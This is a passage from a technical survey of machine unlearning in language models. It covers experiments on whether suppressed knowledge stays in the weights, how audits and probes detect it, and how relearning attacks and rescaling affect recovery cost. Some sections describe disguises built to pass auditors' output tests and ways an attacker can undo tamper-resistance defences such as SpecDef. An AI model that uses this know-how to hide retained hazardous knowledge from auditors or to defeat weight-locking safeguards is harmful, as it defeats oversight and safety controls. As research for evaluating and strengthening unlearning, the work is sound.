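These arguments show that a deceptive model can exist, but not that a developer who honestly tries to remove knowledge is likely to end up with one. Yang and Yeung draw this distinction when they restrict their test to "methods-as-produced", meaning models produced by ordinary unlearning methods without any attempt to defeat the test.

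Training from scratch may avoid useless hidden features. Among the simple networks that Braun and colleagues studied, those with the smallest total squared weights have no spare features, and their hidden layers can differ only by rotation or reflection. In the two-unit example, the incoming weights 3 and −1 of the unused unit add 9 + 1 = 10 to this total without affecting the output, so minimising the total would remove them. Braun and colleagues note that ordinary training may be inherently biased towards such solutions.

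Unlearning starts from a model that already has the features that encode the knowledge, and it may not run long enough to remove them. Once a method has disconnected a feature from the output, there may be little left in training to remove it from the weights. Many training methods use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but this is slow. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, an unused weight loses one millionth of its value per step, or about 0.1 percent in 1,000 steps.

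An ordinary method is less likely to also match the reference on every input by accident. When Brimhall and colleagues compared unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones, an adversary who saw only outputs could often tell which was which. A developer would probably have to aim for an exact match, either to deceive an auditor or in the course of optimising the model heavily for output tests.

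The weaker failure, a match on the tested inputs alone, happens in ordinary unlearning. Yang and Yeung found that methods that train a model to suppress particular wordings of a fact usually left it recoverable through other wordings. An auditor can catch many such failures with new questions, but can't rely on this if they suspect the developer of concealment, because the developer may have prepared for rephrasings as well.

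### When identical outputs are enough

If models A and C give the same output on every input and nobody can ever access their weights, replacing one with the other makes no practical difference to users or attackers. The unused unit in model C computes a measure of danger, but that measure never affects the output.

To keep the weights out of reach, the developer has to leave them unpublished, prevent theft, offer customers no fine-tuning and avoid any later update that could reconnect the old features. The outputs also have to match on every input. Anyone who can see the two-unit model's weights can confirm this from the formula. But an auditor who can only query a language model has a sample of its replies, which can't rule out that some untried phrase would produce a different output.

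## Experiments in which outputs match but the knowledge remains

A developer can deliberately build a model whose outputs match those of a never-trained reference while its weights keep the knowledge, but this doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for this mismatch between outputs and weights in networks they had trained. They tuned a model that knew Korean until its outputs matched those of a model that had never learned any, then measured how fast each learned Korean when trained on it.

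### A model tuned to forget Korean

The two models had 100 million weights each. One was trained on about a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, while the reference model was trained on the English alone.

Lee and colleagues then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's probabilities on both English and Korean text. This is *distillation*, where a student model learns from a teacher's outputs instead of from the words that actually come next. The training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

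KL = Σ P(t) · ln(P(t) / Q(t)),

where P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only if the two agree on every token. If the teacher gives two tokens 50 percent each and the student gives them 90 and 10 percent, the divergence is about 0.51. By the end of the training it was close to zero.

As a control, they distilled the same teacher into a second student, which had the same design but started from random weights.

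Both students and the reference underwent the same relearning attack, which was 500 steps of fine-tuning on about 8 million tokens of Korean. The experimenters tried ten learning rates and recorded the attacker's best result at each stage. The formerly bilingual model regained Korean quickly, while the fresh student learned it about as slowly as the reference. This pattern held at every learning rate.

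A second experiment gave the same result for arithmetic. The original model, with 300 million weights, had learned all four operations from equations and word problems, while the reference model had learned only addition and subtraction. After tuning, the original model's outputs matched the reference model's, but the original relearned multiplication and division much faster than the reference learned them.

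### What the fresh student rules out

The two students had the same teacher, texts and training settings, and ended with nearly the same outputs. They differed only in their starting weights, so the faster relearning must come from something in the original model's weights that remained after the tuning.

The fresh student rules out two other explanations. One is that copying a teacher makes any model quick to relearn, and the other is that the reference's predictions on Korean text contain information about Korean. Either effect would have helped the fresh student too, since it also processed Korean documents during distillation.

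What survived could be Korean vocabulary and grammar, or a more general readiness to learn a second language, since the original model had already learned two. Fine-tuning all three models on a language none of them had seen would help distinguish these possibilities. The match is an average over many texts, so the outputs may still differ on some inputs.

In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues destroyed the old weights by degrees. They suppressed the original model's Korean with an ordinary unlearning method and then mixed random noise into its weights:

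new weights = (1 − α) · old weights + α · β · noise,

where α sets how much of the old weights to replace and β scales the noise. They then distilled the suppressed model into this damaged copy to repair its English. The larger α was, the more slowly the repaired model relearned Korean, and the relationship was roughly linear. For multiplication and division, the benefit became clear only when α was at least 0.55.

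At its strongest, this method made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. Such a model has lost the skill by Google DeepMind's recovery standard, but producing it took 60 to 80 percent of the computation needed for retraining.

### Testing the tests on known cases

Researchers usually infer suppression from a test without knowing whether the test is reliable. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked several tests on models whose contents were known in advance. The study used 156 invented people, each born in one of 12 cities, and two small language models, GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and Qwen3-0.6B (596 million). Of these people, 48 were to be forgotten and 60 retained, and the other 48 were controls whom no model learned about. Each language model had three versions:

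- The *present* model learned the birth cities of the 108 people outside the control group.
- The *absent* model started from the same base but learned only about the 60 people to be retained.
- The *suppressed* model was a copy of the present model that went through unlearning with its lower layers frozen.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each working on the activations from the layer below. The frozen layers compute the same activations as in the present model, so they still hold any information they had about the birth cities, and only the top layers could learn to keep it out of the outputs.

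Unlearning continued until the model named the right city for at most 15 percent of the forgotten people, without much damage to its other abilities. The absent models named the right city 2 to 6 percent of the time.

To compare two models, Kaleem used the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A test gives each forgotten person a score in each model. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen score from one model is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other, with ties counting as half. Suppose the suppressed model's scores for three people are 3, 5 and 8, and the absent model's are 1, 4 and 6. The suppressed model's score is higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A value of 0.5 means the test doesn't distinguish the models, and 0 or 1 means it separates them perfectly.

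Scores based on answers distinguished the suppressed models from the absent ones with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55, or 0.51 to 0.58 with paraphrased questions. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference in accuracy, so 0.55 corresponds to a gap of ten percentage points. This is about what one would expect if the suppressed model is right 15 percent of the time and the absent model 5 percent. The outputs therefore match less closely than in the Korean experiment, where the tuning covered every token's probability.

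Three tests that require access to the weights did much better, with values from 0.65 to 1.00:

- A linear probe tried to read the birth city from the model's activations.
- The *logit lens* applied the model's final output step to activations from a middle layer, to see which city the model would favour if it stopped there.
- A relearning test fine-tuned the model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy improved on the other half, compared with fine-tuning on the controls.

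The third test is a held-out test, because the attacker never supplies the cities that the model has to name, though Kaleem describes it as a measure of relearning speed.

On GPT-2, absent models trained from different random seeds scored between 0.44 and 0.56 when compared with each other, so values above 0.8 are very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Probes and relearning disagree

Kaleem then applied the three tests to models treated with two ordinary unlearning methods, RMU and negative preference optimisation (NPO). RMU pushes activations on the forgotten material towards a random direction. NPO is a version of gradient ascent designed to damage the model less. The AUROC values below compare each model with the absent model.

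| Test | Suppressed models | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gain on held-out people | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

The probe results indicated that RMU had removed the facts completely. But fine-tuning on half of the people brought back many of the other half's birth cities, so the weights must still have contained them. Kaleem suggests that relearning may depend on the weights staying close to their old values, even when the activations no longer carry a simple trace of the facts. The result also weakens the inference Li and colleagues drew from a linear probe that did only slightly better than chance on their unlearned model.

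The evidence on NPO is less clear. Its results on Qwen3, 0.58 to 0.61, are barely above the 0.58 that Kaleem counts as a failure when it comes from paraphrased questions. The relearning test also used only one absent model, so the chance variation in its results is unknown. The average gains look more convincing. On a scale from 0 (the absent model) to 1 (the present model), the NPO models on Qwen3 scored 0.70 to 0.84, but Kaleem warns that this scale is unstable when those two models barely differ.

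A cruder internal measure failed on the known cases. A model passes if its activations for the forgotten people moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the controls. The measure rejected a GPT-2 edit that provably removes all linear information about the cities, and it accepted a suppressed Qwen3 model in which 27 of the 28 layers were unchanged.

Output tests can also make a model appear to have forgotten what it still knows. In an early version of the study, padding added to short prompts shifted the position of every word for GPT-2. The model then gave one correct answer a probability of about 2 percent, compared with 99.9 percent when the prompt was run alone. Before any unlearning, the present model seemed not to know 62 percent of the people it was supposed to forget.

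### How one training step can break a match

Image classifiers show a similar gap. Yong and colleagues removed one class of pictures from classifiers, using methods that lowered accuracy on that class to about zero. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on five pictures from the class. For comparison, they did the same with ten models retrained without the class, and seven of these reached 90 percent accuracy on new pictures of it after 44 to 48 passes through the five examples. Models treated with a method called SSD needed only 25 to 35 passes, and those treated with POUR-D needed 15 or 16 when they recovered at all. Models treated with a third method, Amnesiac, never recovered within the limit.

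Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that a match in outputs can disappear after a single training step. Let φ(x) be the activations that feed a model's output layer. If an attacker trains only that layer, for one step on example i, the output for example j changes by

−η · (φ(x_i) · φ(x_j)) · g_i,

where η is the step size and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output for example i. Two models with the same outputs have the same g_i. They will stay matched after any such step only if the product φ(x_i) · φ(x_j) is also the same in both models for every pair of examples.

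Suppose this product is 10 for two virology questions in a model that still has knowledge of virology, and 0 in the reference model. Training on the first question then changes the answer to the second in the model that has the knowledge, but not in the reference model. This is one way that training on some forgotten facts can bring back others.

Dolgova and colleagues also tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers. They froze each model's activations and trained a new output layer on the retained pictures and half of the forgotten ones. The more a model's internal features differed from those of retrained models, the more its accuracy on the forgotten pictures differed. Replacing mismatched features with those of the retrained models reduced the accuracy gap more than replacing them with random features did.

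*UNO* (2025) tested unlearning on image generators with a short relearning attack. Every unlearned model recovered more of the forgotten material than the retrained reference did for celebrity portraits, but less for handwritten digits. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model that behaves as if it has forgotten will relearn faster than the reference.

### Two disguises that passed output tests

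Yang and Yeung measured how often output tests accept a model whose knowledge is known to be suppressed. They trained nine language models, each with at most 1.7 billion weights, on made-up facts, using five random seeds per model, for 45 combinations in total. Their main test, the *screen*, rejects a model if it gives the forgotten facts too high a probability compared with facts that no model learned. In all 45 combinations, the screen rejected the model that had learned the facts, and in 44 it accepted the reference model that had never been trained on them.

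The first disguise was the program that routes questions about the forgotten subjects to a model that never learned them. The program failed the screen in 35 combinations and passed it in 10.

The second disguise left the model unchanged but subtracted 10 from the *logit* of each forgotten answer, which is the model's raw score for a token before it converts scores to probabilities. This multiplies the odds of the answer by e^−10, or about 0.000045. An answer with a probability of 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, falls to odds of about 0.0004 to 1, which is a probability of 0.04 percent and a loss of 7.8. A model that never learned the fact might well have a similar loss.

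The screen alone accepted this disguise in 28 of the 45 combinations, because it detects only answers that are too probable. The full set of output tests also required the loss on the forgotten facts to be close to the reference's, which reduced the number accepted to 12. In those 12, subtracting 10 happened to put the loss within the range normally covered by separate retrainings of the reference. That range was widest for the Qwen models, which accounted for many of the failures. Someone who knew the reference's loss could choose how much to subtract to match it, and would probably pass more often.

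Ordinary unlearning rarely matched the reference this well. Yang and Yeung made 820 models with standard methods, and 498 failed the screen. Of the 322 that passed, only 28 percent were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts. A strict test of probabilities can therefore catch many models that a test of accuracy would miss, unless someone designed them to pass the stricter test.

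The results also depend on how the test questions are worded. Some models seemed close to the reference when the test used the wordings from training. On new wordings, their loss on the forgotten facts was on average 2.82 below the never-learned level, which makes the right answers about 17 times as probable.

### When a forgotten answer is too improbable

Suppression can also push the right answer's probability below what a model that never learned it would assign. A model that never learned where a person was born should not systematically rank the true city below other cities. But many unlearning methods keep rewarding a lower probability for the answer being unlearned, however low it already is.

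Kaleem found that every unlearned model tested had a higher loss on the forgotten cities than the absent model. On GPT-2, the absent model's average loss was 9, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.01 percent for the right answer. The suppressed models had losses of 28 and 46, and the NPO models 33 and 36. On Qwen3, the absent model's loss was about 11, compared with 19 for RMU, 35 to 58 for NPO and about 70 for the suppressed models. The AUROC was 0.10 to 0.17, so the absent model gave the right answer a higher probability in 83 to 90 percent of pairs. This signal detected the RMU and NPO models in which probes had found no remaining knowledge.

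Part of the drop under NPO was general damage, because NPO also raised the loss on the control people by 10 to 17, although no model had learned anything about them. The loss on the forgotten people rose by 8 to 10 more than that on GPT-2 and by 13 to 32 more on Qwen3. Under RMU, the change in loss on the control people was too small to distinguish from zero, so nearly the whole effect was specific to the forgotten people.

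Lee and colleagues' results on Korean fit the same pattern. Combining gradient ascent on Korean with normal training on English raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 35. Training the model instead to spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary raised the loss to 12.4. Yang and Yeung also found that gradient ascent and NPO went far past the reference. Kaleem cites their figure of 2.82 as further evidence, but it shows the opposite error, since the forgotten answers in those models were too probable.

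This favours output tests. An auditor needs only the probabilities of the answers, which is the second level of access, and something to compare them with, ideally a reference model never trained on the forgotten facts. Other facts the model was never taught could serve as a rough substitute, provided that the forgotten facts are no easier than these to infer from what the model still knows.

The auditor should check the probability of the forgotten answer itself, because a broad measure of similarity can miss a large difference there. For example, if the reference model gives an answer a probability of 0.012 percent and the unlearned model gives it 10^−20, that answer adds only about 0.005 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

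### Tuning towards the reference

The signal depends on the unlearning method overshooting, and a method that trains the model to match the reference should not overshoot. In the Korean experiment, the distillation penalised any departure from the reference's probabilities, whether too high or too low. The right answers should therefore have ended up about as probable as in the reference, yet the model still relearned Korean much faster.

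A developer would seldom tune a model in exactly this way, because it requires the never-trained reference, and someone who has that can release it instead. But a developer might estimate what the reference would predict. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, do this for facts that a model learned in fine-tuning. Their method, SHIFT, works in rounds:

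1. It makes a temporary copy of the model and moves its weights halfway back to their values before fine-tuning.
2. It briefly retrains the copy on the material to be kept.
3. It measures how the copy's predictions on the forgotten material differ from the current model's, and doubles the difference, because the copy went only halfway. The first round skips the doubling.
4. It trains the current model to match the resulting predictions, while keeping its predictions on the retained material the same.

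SHIFT was tested on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. The overshoot score is 0 for the reference, close to −100 before unlearning, and positive if the forgotten text looks less familiar to the model than text it has never seen. NPO scored between −100 and +52, depending on the learning rate. In a run twice the usual length, SHIFT's score rose towards 0 without passing it. A search for improbable answers would probably not flag a model that doesn't overshoot.

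Luong and Chen also attacked the unlearned models by fine-tuning them on half of the forgotten authors and testing them on the other half. On a combined measure of memorisation and answer quality, SHIFT ended within 0.008 of a reference that had gone through the same attack. The next closest method was 2.4 times as far away. Here, tuning towards the reference seems to have both hidden the signal and reduced what an attacker could recover.

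Several differences could explain why the Korean experiment had a different result. Korean made up half of that model's training, while the facts about the invented authors came from a short fine-tuning stage, and Deeb and Roger found that facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to remove. TOFU may also be a weak test of recovery, because training on some authors teaches the style of the answers about the others, which could raise every model's score. SHIFT needs the weights from before the model learned the material, so it can't remove knowledge learned in pretraining, where such weights may not exist.

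### Small models and invented facts

These experiments use small models because each experiment needs at least one reference model never trained on the facts, and some need several. The facts are invented, so no other document contains them and experimenters can know what the reference lacks. Kaleem's facts are also one word long, with 48 forgotten people for each model. Real knowledge of virology consists of many connected facts and skills, which a model may store differently.

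The results could be misleading in either direction. A model whose training was half Korean probably has much more structure for Korean than a large model has for one hazardous technique, so its advantage in relearning may be unusually large. By contrast, the models learned the invented birth cities in a few passes of fine-tuning. If such facts are easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, methods that failed on them are likely to do worse on that knowledge. The suppressed models also cover only one way of hiding knowledge, which is to leave it in unchanged lower layers, and a test that detects it there may miss it elsewhere.

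Some evidence comes from more realistic material. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), whose experiments include WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, compares versions of two unlearning methods that leave almost the same accuracy on the forgotten questions. After fine-tuning, one method consistently gave lower accuracy on held-out questions than the other. Nearly equal scores before fine-tuning therefore did not mean that equal amounts of knowledge remained.

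Lee and colleagues also tried their method on WMDP, with Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion weights. They added no noise and only shrank the unlearned model's weights by a quarter before distilling. The resulting model relearned biology and cybersecurity more slowly than one that had only been unlearned. Its score on a general knowledge exam also fell by about 5 percent, perhaps because they distilled on only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training had used. They had no version of Gemma trained without the hazardous material, so they couldn't measure how far their model still was from one.

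## Whether recovery cost measures knowledge

On the recovery view, relearning speed is evidence of what the weights contain. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that information and relearning speed are separate quantities and that one doesn't determine the other.

Like Deeb and Roger, they measure information as mutual information, in two versions. The first is between the weights and the harmful training data, and it is zero if a filter discarded all of that data and the remaining data was independent of it. The second is between the right answers and a model's internal representation of the questions, and it is zero if no probe, however complex, could do better than guessing. They mainly argue against the hope that bringing either quantity to zero makes a model slow to retrain. But their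 argument also casts doubt on the opposite inference, that a model lacks the knowledge if it is slow to retrain.

### Rescaling attention weights

The attention layers of a language model control how much each token draws on other tokens. Each layer multiplies a token's activations by a matrix of query weights to get one list of numbers, the query, and by a matrix of key weights to get another, the key. The layer scores how strongly one token attends to another by multiplying the first token's query by the second token's key, entry by entry, and adding up the results.

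The query and key weights affect the output only through the dot products of queries and keys. Anyone with the weights can therefore multiply every query weight by a number α and divide every key weight by α without changing any attention score. This *function-preserving rescaling* takes one pass over the weights and needs no data.

Fine-tuning does change, as an example with one pair of weights shows. Suppose the query weight is 2 and the key weight is 3, so their product is 6. Suppose also that training on the attacker's data lowers this product. If the gradient with respect to the product is 1 and the step size is 0.01, each weight falls by 0.01 times the other weight.

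| Version | Query weight | Key weight | Product | Product after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1.97 × 2.98 ≈ 5.87 |
| Rescaled, α = 10 | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 19.997 × 0.1 ≈ 2.00 |

The original and rescaled versions give the same output, but one training step moves the product of the query and key weights about 30 times as far in the rescaled version. In general, plain gradient descent on the rescaled model acts like gradient descent on the original with the step size η changed to η/α² for the query weights and α²η for the key weights. With α = 8, the steps are 64 times larger for the key weights and 64 times smaller for the query weights. This can speed up an attack or slow it down, depending on which weights need to move and whether the larger steps overshoot.

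The formula holds only for plain gradient descent. Adam, a more common optimiser, moves each weight by an amount that depends little on the size of its gradient, so rescaling should change the effective step sizes by a factor of about α instead of α².

Rescaling a model's weights leaves the information in them unchanged, because anyone can reverse the rescaling and infer whatever they could have inferred from the old weights. A guarantee that depends only on information must therefore set the same minimum number of recovery steps for every rescaled version of a model, and that minimum can't be higher than the number the fastest version needs.

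### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues tried this on two of the models from *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered one and the one with the strictest filter. They set aside 100 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions and fine-tuned all of each model's weights on the rest, using plain gradient descent with one learning rate. Each run made one pass through the training questions, in 293 updates of four questions each. They fine-tuned each model three times, with the questions in a different order each time, and checked accuracy every 25 updates.

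| Model | α | Median updates to 60% training accuracy | Final training accuracy | Final held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Before rescaling, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. Rescaled with α = 8, it matched the unfiltered model's training accuracy. Slowing down the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though its outputs were unchanged and it had been trained on all the biology text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering once rescaling is taken into account, though they limit the finding to these runs and this number of updates.

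The filtered model scored 14.7 percentage points lower than the unfiltered model on the held-out questions before rescaling, and six points lower after it. With only 100 questions, each score has a sampling error of about five points, and repeating the runs doesn't reduce that error because every run used the same questions. The remaining gap could therefore be a real effect of filtering or a result of which questions happened to be held out.

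The comparison is also uneven, because the experimenters sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one without trying to speed up the latter. Some other α might have brought the unfiltered model to 60 percent in 50 updates, and filtering would then have kept its advantage. Slowing the unfiltered model shows that the ranking depends on the scaling, but an attacker who received the slowed model could undo the scaling.

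The two models also started at different scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50 percent on WMDP's biology questions. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the filtered model's starting score at 41 percent in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. The filtered model therefore had to gain about twice as much to reach 60 percent, yet after rescaling it took the same number of updates. The unfiltered model knew more biology at the start, but the number of updates it needed to reach 60 percent didn't reflect this.

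Relearning speed may be a poor measure of knowledge, or this attack may have mostly taught the models to take the exam. The original attack used 305 million tokens of scientific text, whereas this one used 1,172 exam questions. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent, and the unscaled filtered model ended at 45.3 percent on the held-out questions. Testing the models without showing them the options side by side would help separate exam technique from knowledge of biology, but Rosati and colleagues report only multiple-choice results.

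The earlier Rosati paper found that learning rates matter as much as scaling. The filtered model reached only 48 percent in 510 steps at a rate of 0.00001, but passed 60 percent in about 126 steps at three times that rate. At the higher rate, versions of Llama-3.1-8B treated with nine other methods took between 20 and 66 steps. Filtering still looked strongest, but the comparison is rough because the base models differed.

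### A label that survives fifty updates

Rosati and colleagues also construct a model that keeps all its information about a label but relearns the label no faster than a model that never saw it. The model has one weight, θ, which starts at zero, and outputs θ for every input. One harmful example has a label Y, either +1 or −1, and every safe example has the label 0.

Let the loss be half the squared error and the step size 0.1. Each update then moves the weight a tenth of the way towards the current label. The harmful example moves it from 0 to 0.1 · Y, and every safe example afterwards multiplies it by 0.9. After 50 safe updates,

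θ = 0.1 × 0.9^50 × Y ≈ 0.0005 · Y.

The output is now almost zero, but its sign still gives the label with certainty.

An attacker then fine-tunes the model on the harmful example, again with a step size of 0.1. The loss starts at about 0.4995, and each step multiplies it by 0.81. The number of steps needed to bring it down to 0.01 is

ln(0.4995 / 0.01) / −ln(0.81) ≈ 18.6,

so the attacker needs 19 steps. A weight of exactly zero has a starting loss of 0.5 and also needs 19. Even if the harmful example had been the last one in training, the attacker would have needed 18. The ratio of recovery costs is 19/19 = 1, so a relearning test would report that the model had lost a label it still holds.

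An attacker who knows how the model was built can instead read the label from the sign of the weight, without any training or labelled examples. The model's output is the weight itself, so a tester who saw the output to four decimal places could do the same. Rounding the weight to two decimal places would erase this information.

In a large model, later training could weaken a fact in a similar way, but nobody would know which of billions of weights to read. Rosati and colleagues looked for a related effect in Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. They inserted a fixed amount of target text into a longer run of ordinary training and varied when it appeared. In both tasks, later exposure tended to make recovery faster. Two models could therefore be trained on the same target text and still differ in recovery cost. The experiment didn't measure how much information each model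 kept, so only the one-weight model shows that recovery cost can change while the information stays exactly the same.

### No information and recovery in one step

Their opposite case is a model that holds no information about the target but acquires it in a single update. The input X is +1 or −1, and the right answer Y equals X. The model outputs a · X, and the developer releases it with a = 0, so its output is always zero, whatever the right answer is.

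For any example, the loss is ½(a − 1)², so the gradient at a = 0 is −1. One gradient step of size 1 moves a to 1, which makes every answer correct. A developer who filters the training data could produce the model with a = 0 by starting a at zero and training the rest of the network only on safe data. The weights would also be independent of the harmful data, so both of Rosati and colleagues' measures of information would be zero.

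The speed comes from the model's structure, since the input already contains the answer and the attacker only has to switch on a connection. Recovery can also be very slow with the same model. If it outputs a · b · X, the weights (a, b) = (0, 1) and (0, 0) both give an output of zero. Gradient descent reaches the right answer in one step from (0, 1) but never moves from (0, 0), where both gradients are zero. An attacker who noticed this could set b to 1 by hand.

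An experiment on Pythia-160M shows how artificial such barriers can be. The experimenters froze the model and attached a small news-topic classifier whose internal representation was zero for every input. They multiplied the signal reaching the trainable part by a factor s. With s = 1, training usually reached 70 percent accuracy after a single update. With s = 0.02 it took about 306 updates, and with s = 0.015 it did not reach 70 percent within 500. This scaling has exactly the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by s². For s = 0.02, raising the rate from 0.1 to 250 gives the same training run as s = 1, apart from rounding. An auditor who tried only one learning rate would have seen large differences in recovery cost, even though none of the classifiers contained any knowledge of the topics.

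### Whether the attacker recovers or teaches

A defender of recovery tests can reply that the attacker recovered nothing in the one-step case. The attacker's training example contained the answer, so the attacker taught it to the model. As with the twenty door codes, quick learning alone doesn't show prior knowledge.

This reply shows that quick learning does not prove hidden knowledge. The released model in the one-step case is itself a never-trained reference, so its ratio is 1 and the recovery standard gives the correct result, that no knowledge remained. The example refutes the separate claim that a model without the knowledge must be hard to teach.

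Testing on held-out facts distinguishes recovering knowledge from teaching it, even after the weights are rescaled. If the weights and the attacker's facts together contain no information about the held-out answers, no computation on them can produce any, however the attacker rescales the weights, chooses the learning rate or prolongs the training. This is the *data processing inequality*, a basic theorem about mutual information. Rescaling therefore cannot cause a false alarm, but it can cause a miss by making the attack too slow to work in the time allowed.

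The theorem requires the held-out answers to be independent of everything the attacker supplies. They are not independent in the one-step model, where an attacker who trains only on X = 1 also gets the right answer for X = −1. Both answers follow from one rule that the model's design already fits, so the result only looks like recovery of a held-out fact. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by using invented birthdays.

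The 100 held-out questions in the reanalysis of *Deep Ignorance* don't meet this requirement, because they come from the same exam as the training questions, have the same authors and cover some of the same subjects. The filtered model's rise to 54 percent could therefore come from exam technique, from general biology that the training made easier to use, or from material the filter missed. Only the last would mean that the filter failed to keep out target knowledge.

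Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, ran a cleaner test on small two-layer networks. These networks recognise whether an input satisfies any of several clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on", and the clauses are visible in the first-layer weights. The researchers removed one clause with three unlearning methods, then fine-tuned the networks either on the removed clause or only on the others. They counted a network as recovered when it recognised 80 percent of the inputs that satisfied the removed clause.

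| Unlearning method | Median passes when trained on the removed clause | Median passes when trained on other clauses | Runs recovered from other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 | 46% |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 | 83% |
| Distillation | 17 | Never within 60 | 0% |

The task-vector method trains a copy of the model on the unwanted material and then shifts the original's weights in the opposite direction. The distillation method trains a student network to learn from the original using only the other clauses.

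Training on the removed clause brought it back in every network, and the distilled networks took only about twice as long as the others. The attacker supplied the clause in the training data, so this result could reflect new learning as well as recovery. Training on the other clauses gave no information about the removed one, so it could only return from what was left in the weights, and it never returned in the distilled networks.

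Reading the weights directly supported this result. After gradient ascent and the task-vector method, the weights that encode clauses pointed in almost the same direction as before. In the distilled networks, they did not resemble the originals. Kodama and colleagues also found that when unrelated training changed a weakened clause, it moved the weights almost straight back along the path unlearning had taken. Nobody can yet read a large language model this way, and real facts overlap more than these clauses do.

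### Taking the cheapest attack

Another reply to Rosati and colleagues is that their experiments don't measure recovery cost as its supporters define it, by the attack in the family that needs the fewest resources. An attacker who is allowed to train a model should surely also be allowed to multiply some of its weights by eight, so the family should include rescaling the weights and reading them directly.

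*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) defines cost this way for a related problem, which is how to make fine-tuning a published model require a lot of compute. The cost is the fewest GPU-hours that any feasible strategy needs. If an attacker has to search for a good learning rate, the failed trials count too.

Under this definition, rescaling can make little difference. An attacker who receives a slow version can convert it to a fast one and then train that, so

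C(slow version) ≤ C(fast version) + cost of finding and applying the rescaling.

Applying the rescaling takes almost no compute, and finding it is often easy. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that an attacker can compare the sizes of weights in neighbouring layers and rebalance them. If someone has hidden the imbalance by inserting a matrix and its inverse between two layers, the attacker can multiply the layers together and factor the product in a standard way. But the balanced version may not be the one that learns fastest. The filtered model learned faster with α = 8 than in its original form, and an attacker might need several runs to discover that.

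In the one-weight model, the minimum falls from 19 steps to almost nothing once the family includes reading the sign. The ratio is then close to zero, because the never-trained weight has no sign to read and the attacker would have to get the label elsewhere. This fixes the measure only because someone already knew where the label was. In a large model, the auditor can include only the ways of reading weights that people have invented, and these can miss recoverable facts. In Kaleem's results with RMU, a linear probe did not detect facts that fine-tuning then brought back.

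Other defences are harder to undo than a simple rescaling. The earlier paper by Rosati and colleagues introduces one called SpecDef. It takes a weight matrix's largest *singular values* (the factors by which the matrix stretches its input in different directions), multiplies them by a large number, and adds a layer that cancels the effect so the outputs stay the same. The loss then curves so sharply that ordinary training steps overshoot and wreck the model, while steps small enough to be safe are too small for it to learn anything. When Rosati and colleagues applied a multiplier of 10,000 to five layers of an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning broke the model at every learning rate they tried.

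They also prove that an informed attacker can undo this. The attacker replaces a matrix that stretches its input a million times with three matrices that each stretch it a hundred times. The product is the same, but training behaves normally again. In one test with a single altered layer and a multiplier of a million, adding two layers let the model relearn to 60 percent accuracy in 100 steps. When they had altered nearly every layer of a much smaller model, with a multiplier of ten million, the attacker had to make the model about ten times larger, and each training step took almost three times as long.

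SpecDef removed no knowledge, but someone who counted only training steps in the ordinary attack would conclude that it had made the knowledge unrecoverable. The recovery cost is much lower under the least demanding attack, but still higher than for an unprotected model.

*Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking* (Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for spectral deformation on Evo, a model trained on DNA sequences. Ordinary full fine-tuning on viral data made the model worse at predicting which viruses cause disease and which hosts they infect. An attacker who split the matrices gained the ability to predict disease, but needed more compute.

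### Treating the reference equally

Taking the minimum doesn't help if a defence makes the recovery cost high for every known attacker. Sakamoto and colleagues built such a defence by replacing parts of a language model with much deeper stacks of small layers that compute nearly the same function. Running the model requires only a forward pass, which can discard intermediate results, but training has to store or recompute them for every layer. The added depth therefore makes training require a lot of memory or compute.

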